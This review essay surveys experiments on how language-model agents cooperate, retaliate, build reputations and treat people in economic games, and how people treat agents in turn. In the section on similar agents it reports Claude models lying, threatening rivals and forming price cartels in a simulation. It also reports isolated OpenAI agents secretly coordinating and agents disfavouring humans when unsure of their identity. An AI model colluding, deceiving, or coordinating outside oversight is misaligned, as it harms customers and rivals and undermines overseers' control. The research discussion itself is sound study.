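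Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding the agents' earnings from one another, which might reduce rivalry. Groups running on GPT-4.1 mini more than doubled their output, while those on Claude Sonnet 4 produced 15% less. But the change also removed the agents' memory of their own earlier reasoning, so the results don't show the effect of hiding earnings alone.

Mediators seem to work better. A human mediator mostly helps two sides understand each other and find terms, but in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) a mediator is a set of published rules that makes a player's choice if the player agrees. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If both players have handed over their choice, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one has, the mediator defects for that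 player.

Suppose B has handed its choice to the mediator. If A does the same, it gets 2. If A plays for itself, the mediator defects on B's behalf, and A gets at most 1. If B plays for itself instead, the mediator defects on behalf of A, which is A's best move anyway. So A never does worse by using the mediator, and it doesn't need to trust or like B.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas. The agents could hand their choice to a mediator, whose rules they proposed and voted on. Without help, the agents achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with about 70% with a mediator. They mostly justified their choices by self-interest, as the incentive view would predict. The oldest model, GPT-4o, did much worse than the others. It sometimes concluded that handing over its choice was best, but then chose partly at random to stay unpredictable.

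This is good evidence that one remedy works on agents, but it doesn't show that the methods of human mediation work on them too. To find that out, researchers could return to the three agents with incompatible instructions and vary what a mediator can do. In some runs, the mediator would only explain each agent's instructions to the other two. In the rest, it could also make binding decisions. If explanations alone ended the conflict, the agents had been fighting partly over a misunderstanding, as people often do. If only binding decisions ended it, the dispute was about incentives, and a mediator's skill at listening would do little to resolve it.

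Researchers need a similar comparison to learn how contact affects agents. They could let some agents talk about anything except their instructions, and show others their rivals' instructions without letting them talk. Among people, friendly contact can change how one side feels about the other even when it doesn't settle the dispute. If agents make peace only when they learn what their rivals have been told to do, contact works on them by passing on information.

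To test shared goals, the researchers could break the machine so that repairing it takes all three agents, then give them incompatible jobs again. If agents are like Sherif's boys, those that have repaired the machine together several times should treat one another better in the next dispute. Some agents should face that dispute with their old partners and a record of the repairs, some with the same partners but no record, and some with strangers. If the record reduces sabotage only against the old partners, cooperation has changed how the agents treat those partners, as it did at the camp. If it reduces sabotage against strangers just as much, the agents have probably learned a general habit of cooperating. If it makes no difference, the shared goal produced cooperation only while the machine was broken.

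## Reciprocity, reputation and commitment among agents that can be copied

Agents that have repaired a machine together might treat one another well afterwards because each expects to need the others again, which is often why people cooperate. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lists five mechanisms behind human cooperation, which the biologist Martin Nowak set out in 2006. Kin selection doesn't fit today's agents, and two others concern neighbours in a network and competition between groups. The remaining two are direct reciprocity, where people return favours, and indirect reciprocity, where they help those with a reputation for helping. Both require someone to remember who did what, but an operator can wipe an agent's memory, rename it or run a thousand copies of it.

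A prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effects of these changes. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

### What retaliation depends on

Retaliation can make cheating unprofitable if w, the chance after each round that the same two agents meet again, is high enough. With these payoffs, and a partner B that never cooperates again once A has cheated, A does at least as well by cooperating if

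3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

which works out as w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, the same threshold as in Clifton's version of the game. If w is 0.8, for example, A can expect 15 points in total from cooperating and 9 from cheating.

The threat works only if B remembers that A cheated. If B's operator wipes B's memory between rounds, B treats every round as the first and cooperates. A can then take 5 points every time, so it scores more by cheating however likely another round is. If A's memory is wiped instead, B still retaliates, but A doesn't know why and may take B to be hostile. An operator who wants an agent to escape punishment has to change the agent's name.

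Retaliation also works badly when players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10 of 10, so both players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that repeated games have many stable outcomes, including permanent defection, so the players still have to settle on the same one. They also note that cooperation can collapse suddenly. In one model they cite, news of a defection spreads through a network and other players then defect on the defector. As conditions gradually change in this model, the largest group that can keep cooperating drops abruptly from all the players to none.

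### How language models play repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 against a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the program immediately, it would have scored 72 and the program 82.

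GPT-4 therefore behaved much like B in the example, but probably not for the reason the theory gives. It didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of further rounds, whereas people often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again, as people do, when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, though the remark may also have acted as a hint to forgive.

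Other models are more forgiving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave occasional defections more readily than people do. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 well-known strategies, and they did about as well as the best of them. The models were generous but retaliated when provoked, and they detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds.

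Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers, using the 3, 1, 5 and 0 payoffs from the example. The models were told there would be ten rounds, and the two options had neutral labels. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. (People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round games.) A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Over successive releases, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 56.8%. An operator who upgrades an agent may therefore unintentionally change how it treats its partners.

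A model's behavior in the last round gives some idea of why it cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, the last. This fits reciprocity, since it stopped cooperating when nobody could punish it for defecting, though an agent using backward induction would defect from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people, so it can't have been cooperating only to avoid punishment. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may not apply backward induction.

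In Liu's experiment, a model stopped defecting in the final round once the game had no name and neutral labels. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the final round despite neutral labels, so it was responding to more than the words. It may have recognised the game from its payoffs, which are almost as well known as its name.

Some older models may have misunderstood the rules. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* checks for this with the harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated every time, but the other models did not always cooperate. This suggests that confusion also caused part of those models' behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma.

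### Paying to keep others honest

In larger groups, a player who withholds cooperation to punish one cheat also hurts everyone else. People often accept a loss to punish the cheat directly instead. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language-model agents do the same in a public-goods game, where each player can contribute to a pot that benefits everyone.

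Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decided how many to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. If everyone contributed everything, each agent got 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each kept its 20. But an agent got back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, tokens for each token it contributed, so each ended the round with the most tokens by contributing nothing.

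Each round, agents also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the first group received 20 extra tokens, and could spend one to give another member a token or to take three away. With all seven agents in that group, a member that contributed nothing would save about 15 tokens, but would lose 18 if the others each spent just one token on punishing it. However, each member had an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

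In a game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based on an experiment with people, agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed. Economists often use punishment to explain people's contributions, but the agents reached a similar level largely without it. They used about one punishment for every 17 rewards, while people used about five for every three. Individual reputations cannot explain the agents' contributions either, because the researchers gave the agents new labels every round.

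OpenAI's reasoning models did worse. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and about 69% of their contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Some reasoned explicitly, and correctly, that contributing nothing would earn them the most in the group without sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning generally makes agents selfish. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and date from early 2025 or before, and two of the versions had only one run. In Affonso's results, Google's models became more cooperative as they became more capable. Perhaps reasoning mainly helps a model work out which choice benefits it most, which favours free-riding when partners are anonymous but can favour cooperation when the same partner will return and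 remember.

### Reputation when names are cheap

Agents in a large market may rarely meet the same partner twice, so they have to rely on what others report. Suppose strangers cooperate with an agent unless they have heard that it cheats. An agent that always defects then gets 5 points from each partner who hasn't heard and 1 from each who has. If half of them have heard, it averages 3 points, the same as an honest agent. News of its cheating therefore has to reach more than half of its later partners to deter it, however many rounds it plays.

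If A can take a new name after every round, other agents won't know what it did before, and it can keep earning 5 points a round. To make this unprofitable, each name change has to lose A more than 2 points. A person who changes identity loses friends, qualifications and a credit history, which is usually enough of a deterrent. An agent's operator may only have to edit a line in a settings file, so the designer of a market for agents would have to charge for new names or limit what newcomers can do.

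Reputation can also fail when everyone keeps the same name but people disagree about who deserves help. Suppose A sees B cheat and refuses to help B. C, who didn't see B cheat, thinks A is being selfish and refuses to help A. Someone who likes A then thinks badly of C. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models this mathematically, with adaptive players standing in for people. It found that occasional dealings with an artificial agent that followed a fixed rule could bring the players' opinions closer together and increase cooperation.

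Copies have an advantage in tracking reputations because they can share one database and never disagree about anyone's record. But a mistake in the database misleads them all. Pires and Santos model this by assuming that when one artificial agent recalls a reputation wrongly, all the others do too.

Copying also makes it less clear who should have the reputation. One person's cheating is little evidence about their neighbours, but an agent with the same model and instructions as one that cheated will probably cheat in the same situation, whatever its name is. Chen found that an individual's record can override a group label, but between exact copies the individual record adds little. A reputation for the model alone would be unfair to operators who give it better instructions. The operator may be the best choice, because it writes the instructions and, as a registered company, can't change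 its name as easily as an agent can.

### Programs that read each other

Agents might also be able to cooperate in a single round, without reputations. Clifton expected that some would be able to commit more credibly than people can, and program equilibrium shows how this might work. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that both players could submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching.

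Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Each values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give to climate change, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean up their own towns, each gets 30,000. But a fund that cleans up its town while the other gives to climate change gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. People might solve this with matching pledges enforced by a court. If AI systems manage the funds and can read each other's code, the pledge can be written into the code.

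Tennenholtz's solution is fragile, however. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the programs are no longer identical, and both defect even though they work the same way. The funds might also need different code for different causes, so an exact match would be hard to arrange.

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs did this, they would keep running each other and never finish. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain eventually ends and every program along it copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against it gets 5 points 1% of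 the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.04.

Another sturdier version cooperates only if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that when two of these programs meet, both can find their proofs, even though each proof seems to depend on the other. Neither sturdier version requires the two programs to have the same code.

This is harder to apply to language-model agents. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to find out what it will do. An agent can run the other agent instead, but this may be slow, since Oesterheld's method takes about a hundred nested simulations on average. A model can also answer differently each time it is run.

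An agent also has to know that its partner will run the code it has shown. In an example from Clifton's agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, two robots play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program but can't check that the program controls which button the other presses. A dishonest company could similarly publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Agents may therefore need a third party that both sides trust to run the programs, which would make the arrangement more like the mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

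### Choosing alongside a near-copy

A near-copy may be a good partner even if neither agent can see the other's code. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability r. If A cooperates, it can expect 3r points. If A defects, it gets 1 point when B also defects and 5 when B cooperates, so it can expect r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r points. Cooperating has the higher expected score when r is above 5/7, about 71%. When r is 90%, for example, A can expect 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

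Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists think it is, because they judge an act by the payoff one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes, and A's choice has no effect on B's. They favor defecting, since it gets A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. They compare cooperating to get a better partner to leaving an umbrella at home to keep the rain away, since people carry umbrellas more often on rainy days but don't cause rain by carrying them.

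Evidential theorists can reply that two copies that reason evidentially get 3 points each, while two that reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can accept this and agree that agents do better if they are already disposed to cooperate with copies, but still say that this gives A no reason to cooperate once it has to choose. The disagreement matters less to a developer, whose decision about how every copy will behave affects both players. Even a causal theorist would therefore advise the developer to build copies that cooperate with one another.

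"90% similar" could mean different things. The threshold of 5/7 holds if B does the opposite of A whenever it doesn't match. If B instead defects in the remaining cases, whatever A does, A gets an average of 3r by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate when r is above 1/3.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they first did at scores between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its peak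 cooperation rate of 70% at a score of 80%, but never cooperated at the highest scores.

The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the benefit to both players. These explanations may not give the real reasons, but they suggest that the models cooperated for their own expected payoff rather than out of loyalty to agents like themselves.

Relying on similarity could also make agents easy to exploit. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, and some models cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. A defector could show such an agent a false score of 95% and collect 5 points when it cooperates. Letting agents judge similarity for themselves may not help, because models that read another model's reasoning consistently rated it as very similar to their own.

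Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players. If each of six other players has an independent 90% chance of matching A, the chance that all six do is about 53%.

### When similar agents fail or collude

If two exact copies face the same situation and always choose alike, neither can exploit the other. They either both get 3 by cooperating or both get 1 by defecting, and their similarity doesn't determine which. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies all defected at the same time. They would have done better if each had reasoned that the others would probably do whatever it did, but similar agents don't necessarily take their similarity into account.

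Similarity probably also made things worse when Anthropic's agents flooded a shared job queue. In one run, they sent about 20,500 requests for each job that got through. An agent that knew the others would do the same as it did would have asked less often. But agents may also need to behave differently from one another, because copies that all hold back for exactly one minute will all return at once. Computer networks often avoid this by making each device wait a random time before it tries again. Giving each agent a different random number might therefore help more here than teaching the agents to trust one another.

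Taking turns is another solution, but a model may not do it even when it can predict that its opponent will. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players score only if they choose the same option, but each scores more from a different one. Its opponent alternated between the two options. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the opponent's choices correctly from round 5 onwards, but it kept choosing the option that gave it the higher score. It began to take turns once the researchers had it predict the opponent's choice before making its own.

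Cooperation between agents can also harm others. For the colluding sellers in Anthropic's pricing games, keeping prices up was like mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this kind of cooperation makes customers pay more. A reputation system could help a cartel by showing its members who had cut prices.

Training, as well as incentives, can contribute to such collusion. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Their training had included resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training and some business training from a later model. Anderson also warns that if one copy misbehaves in a situation, others in the same situation are likely to do the same, and so thinks a model from a different family should ideally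 monitor them.

Unplanned coordination also happens outside experiments designed to study it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

### How to test a reputation system

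To show that a reputation system built for people works for agents, researchers would need evidence that agents behave better because of their records. They could extend Perrault and Wilder's method, which varies whether future partners see a choice, to a market of strangers. With the payoffs in the example, cheating should become rare once more than half of an agent's later partners can see its record.

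The researchers should also let agents start again under new names. A self-interested agent should change names often if the fee is 1 point and stop if it is 3 points. If agents keep cheating and changing names at the higher fee, the reputation system has failed, even if each name has an accurate record.

Ten independent recommendations for a builder are much stronger evidence than one. Ten ratings from copies of one model may be weaker evidence than ten independent ratings, because the copies may all make the same mistake or all favour agents that write as they do. Researchers could test this by having ten copies of one model and ten different models rate the same group of agents, then checking whose ratings better predict which agents will cheat.

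They should also plant a false report about an honest agent and test whether the agent can recover its reputation. A person with an undeserved bad reputation can often find a partner who hasn't heard the story or doesn't believe it. If every potential partner is a copy that reads the same database, an honest agent may not get another chance to show that it is honest.

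## Conflict and cooperation between people and artificial agents

An agent with a record of honest dealing is a safer partner for other agents, but a person may take the same record as a sign that the agent is easy to cheat. Whether such cheating counts as conflict depends on how the two sides see each other. Goldstein's argument about war between AI systems and humanity requires only two powerful sides whose goals clash. Theories of group conflict also require each side to treat the other as a social partner or a group. If a driver cuts in front of a self-driving car because it always brakes, but doesn't see the car as a social partner or part of a group, these theories explain little about the driver's behavior.

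### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. This may be because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they see a chance to profit from machines they expect to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to separate these explanations. Each participant played one game for money, with either another person or an AI agent that cooperated about as often as people do.

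The clearest result came from the Trust game, with 403 participants. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can then share, so that both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so a second player gained 60 cents by not sharing. 75% of second players shared with a person, but only 34% shared with an agent. Mistrust can't explain the difference, because second players had expected agents to cooperate about as often as people (83% against 79%) and knew when they chose that their partner had cooperated.

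People also cooperated less with agents than with other people in games where both players chose at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate was 49% with a person and 36% with an agent (201 participants). In Chicken, it was 69% with a person and 56% with an agent (204 participants).

To test whether people simply like to beat machines, Karpus and colleagues had 205 people play the Stag Hunt, in which both players get 100 points if both cooperate. A player who defects gets a safe 50, and a partner who cooperated gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperative machine therefore puts a player ahead of it, but earns the player 50 points fewer than cooperating would. Most players cooperated, at a rate of 86% with people and 80% with agents, a difference that could easily be chance. It seems that people took from machines for their own gain and had no wish to hurt them.

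People also felt less guilty about cheating an agent, which could explain the results under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the one Hughes and colleagues built into their agents. A second player in the Trust game who takes everything is 100 points ahead, so the choice is worth 100 − 100β, where β is the weight on guilt. Sharing is worth 70, so it is better if β is above 0.3. Someone whose β is 0.4 towards people and 0 towards machines would share with a person and cheat a machine, while expecting the same behaviour from both. Karpus and colleagues find this plausible but incomplete. People may also cooperate to repay a sacrifice, and a program that cooperates because someone built it to may not seem to have sacrificed anything.

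Cheating these agents was arguably sensible, since most of them had no use for the money. In four further experiments, half of the participants learned that the agent was earning money for an institution. They still took advantage of the agent in the Trust game, though less clearly in Chicken. But people might behave differently if the loss fell on somebody they could picture rather than on an institution.

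### Japan and the United States

In 2025, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, published results from 600 people in Japan who had played two of the games in 2021. They compared these with the earlier American results. The table gives the share of people who cooperated:

| Choice | US, with a person | US, with an agent | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an agent |
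|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Second players in Japan shared less with agents than with people, and this gap may or may not be due to chance, so the abstract goes too far in describing exploitation of machines as absent there. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in Japan. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is better, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

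Among people who had exploited an agent, guilt averaged 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. These ratings fit the idea that guilt discourages exploitation, although participants rated their guilt only after they had chosen, and these people had exploited their partners anyway. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have feelings, or to imagine a human who benefits from the machine's success, but they haven't tested either explanation.

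### One machine among several people

*Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, January 2026) reports a group experiment that seemed to contradict the American results. The researchers put 236 people into groups of four, each with three people and a bot. Some groups believed the fourth member was human, and the rest knew it was an AI. Each group played ten rounds of a public-goods game, in which every member received 100 tokens a round and the researchers multiplied the shared pot by 1.5.

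The label made almost no difference to how much people contributed. In both kinds of group, contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, and Mutzner and colleagues estimate that the label changed them by at most about 4 tokens. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. The researchers conclude that people follow the group's behaviour whether or not one member is a machine.

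But in this game, anyone who took advantage of the machine also took advantage of the two other people in the group. A member who keeps back 40 tokens gets 15 fewer from the pot and so comes out 25 ahead, while each of the other three members loses 15. Someone who felt guilty only about cheating people would therefore still have most of the usual reason to contribute, whereas in the Trust game only the machine loses. Members also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how much the machine had contributed.

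The evidence that behaviour matters is also weaker than it looks. The researchers controlled one part of the group's behaviour, the bot's strategy. Whether the bot gave everything, nothing or the previous round's average made no clear difference to what people gave. The link between a person's contributions and the group's is a correlation. It was similarly strong under both labels, but the estimate is so rough that people might have responded to others nearly twice as strongly in the "human" groups, or hardly at all.

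Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people believed that all their partners were machines. They cooperated less than with human partners, and only rewards and punishments combined raised cooperation to the same level. This suggests that in a mixed group, the presence of other people keeps cooperation from falling when one member is a machine. Researchers could test this by replacing the people in a group with machines one at a time. Contributions should fall with each replacement if guilt towards people sustains them, but should stay steady if people follow whatever the group does and the machines keep contributing.

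### Partners that can talk

The agents in these games sent no messages. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The partners were people or GPT-4 agents, and each pair exchanged messages before choosing. Each agent had a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. Fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint interest.

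When students knew they were facing machines, they cooperated with fair agents almost as much as with people, and the difference of 0.11 standard deviations could be due to chance. They cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with cooperative agents than with people, and 0.97 less with selfish agents. All three kinds of agent talked fluently, so conversation alone wasn't enough to make students cooperate with machines as much as with people. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and the students rated them more trustworthy than people, yet many students took advantage of them, much as people did with the machines in the Trust game.

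The fair agents sometimes broke their promises. Wang and colleagues think this helped, because people also withdraw cooperation when they expect others not to return it. However, the fair agents reached more agreements to cooperate than pairs of people did, which could account for part of their success. Students who played with them gave the highest estimates of how often their fellow students cooperated, and such estimates were the best predictor of a student's own cooperation. This suggests a norm, but the students made their estimates after the games and may have assumed that others had behaved as they had.

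A more recent experiment found that the penalty can return as people gain experience. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. When players could chat only at the start of each game, people cooperated 79% of the time in the first three games, compared with 60% among pairs of people in an earlier experiment. Researchers who stopped there might have concluded that people cooperate more with machines. But in the last three games, people cooperated 83% of the time with the machine, compared with 94% among pairs of people. When players could chat before every round, the rates in the last three games were 82% with the machine and 99% among pairs of people.

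People who could chat with each other before every round came to trust one another, and by the last three games an estimated 71% of them cooperated unconditionally, compared with 12% of those playing GPT-5.2. People who could chat with GPT-5.2 only at the start most often used a strategy of never cooperating again after a defection. The comparison is imperfect because Anwar and Georgalos took the human pairs from another laboratory's experiment, in which the chats were shorter. Still, people seem to have been willing to cooperate with GPT-5.2 only as long as it cooperated.

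### Generosity, trust and the outgroup

The best summary of one-to-one dealings is *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which combined 146 studies, published from 2003 to 2024, that compared people's responses to human partners and equally capable agents. People were less inclined to help or share with agents (by 0.65 standard deviations) and showed them less moral concern, including guilt (by 0.38). But they relied on agents about as readily as on people (a difference of 0.02). Their strategic choices in economic games differed by only 0.09, which could be chance.

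This supports Karpus and colleagues' explanation, since people trusted agents but cared less about them. It also suggests that the 41-point gap among American second players is unusually large. All the studies paired one person with one partner, so they don't show what happens in a mixed group.

Karpus and colleagues think people don't treat machines as an outgroup. They argue that people cooperate less with human outsiders mainly because they expect less cooperation from them, whereas their participants expected as much cooperation from machines as from people. This argument is incomplete, since people seem to favour their own group partly because they care more about its members. People could therefore expect machines to cooperate but still treat them as outsiders because they don't care about them.

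The averages better support Karpus and colleagues. Among people, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found weaker favouritism in dictator games than in social dilemmas. The pattern is roughly reversed with machines, where the gap is large for helping and sharing, which includes dictator games, and small for strategic choices. The categories don't match exactly, and the figure for helping and sharing rests on only nine studies. But if the reversal is real, people hold back from human outsiders mostly when they need something in return, and from machines mostly when the machine's welfare is the only reason to give, which looks more like indifference than rivalry.

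### How agents treat people

Agents may also see people as outsiders. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, January 2026) adapted Tajfel's experiment for 64 language-model agents in two groups. On each turn, an agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, and the chosen column set how many points two recipients would get. The middle columns gave the recipients about equal points, and columns nearer one end gave more to one recipient at the other's expense. The three kinds of table differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

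Agents favoured their own side with all three kinds of table when both groups consisted of agents. The favouritism disappeared when the instructions described the other group as entirely human. The bias against humans appeared instead when agents were unsure whether the other side was really human, or when the researchers led them to believe that it wasn't.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models absorb favouritism from human text, along with a norm of fairness to humans that applies only when the agent recognises that it is dealing with one. A simpler possibility is that the agent mistakes people for other agents, without being biased against them. If it doubts that it is dealing with a person, it may conclude that it is probably dealing with another agent and treat the person as it would any agent from the other group.

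Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling agents that there is a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that the recipient is human. If agents are only guessing whom they face, favouritism should fall steadily as that chance rises. If the norm applies only when agents are certain that the recipient is human, favouritism should stay high until the chance is close to 100%. Proof of identity would protect people in either case, but under the second explanation even a small doubt about whether they are human would put them at risk.

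The favouritism between groups of agents was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. With enough choices, even a shift from the seventh column to the sixth could be significant. The humans existed only in the instructions, so the agents may have been reacting to the word "human", which developers presumably train models to treat with care.

The agents also gave up nothing of their own. Having to do so would probably reduce their favouritism, as it reduced the effect of group names in Chen's experiment. But it might also end their fairness towards people, because it is easy to split points equally when they belong to someone else. A better test would give agents credits that they need for their own task, and let them keep the credits or pass some to a person or to an agent from another group. If agents keep everything, they are neither biased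 nor fair. If they give less to the person than to the outside agent, they are biased against people in a way that matters.

Such a test should also vary what the agents have seen people do. Two thirds of American second players left a cooperative agent with nothing. An agent that reads a log of such games and copies or reciprocates that behavior could start to treat people badly without identifying with other machines. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that machines that learn from their dealings with people may come to expect less cooperation and offer less. Deutsch's crude law would then hold between people and machines, even though the people were only indifferent at first.

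### Human theories in mixed groups

Of the theories of human conflict and cooperation, conditional cooperation has the most support here. It holds that people give more when others do, and people behaved this way both in groups that included a machine and in repeated games against GPT-5.2. Some evidence, mainly the Chinese students' estimates of what others did, suggests that people also follow norms when dealing with agents. Neither theory requires people to think of machines as equals or as a group.

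These experiments don't test theories about contact and perceived threat, because none of them varied how well people knew agents or how threatened they felt. Zhou and colleagues sorted people's responses into 23 types, and perceived threat isn't among them. To test contact, researchers could have people work with an agent for several weeks and then play the Trust game with that agent, an unfamiliar agent or a person. If contact works as it does between human groups, people should share more with the unfamiliar agent too, rather than making an exception for the one they worked with.

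The Stag Hunt would be a good game for testing whether threat makes people less cooperative with machines. Before the game, some participants could read that agents like their partner are about to take over jobs like theirs, while others read that the agents will do work nobody wants. People who are indifferent to machines should cooperate in both cases, because defecting loses them money. If the participants who read about losing jobs give up 50 points to leave the machine with nothing, realistic conflict theory has begun to apply to artificial agents.
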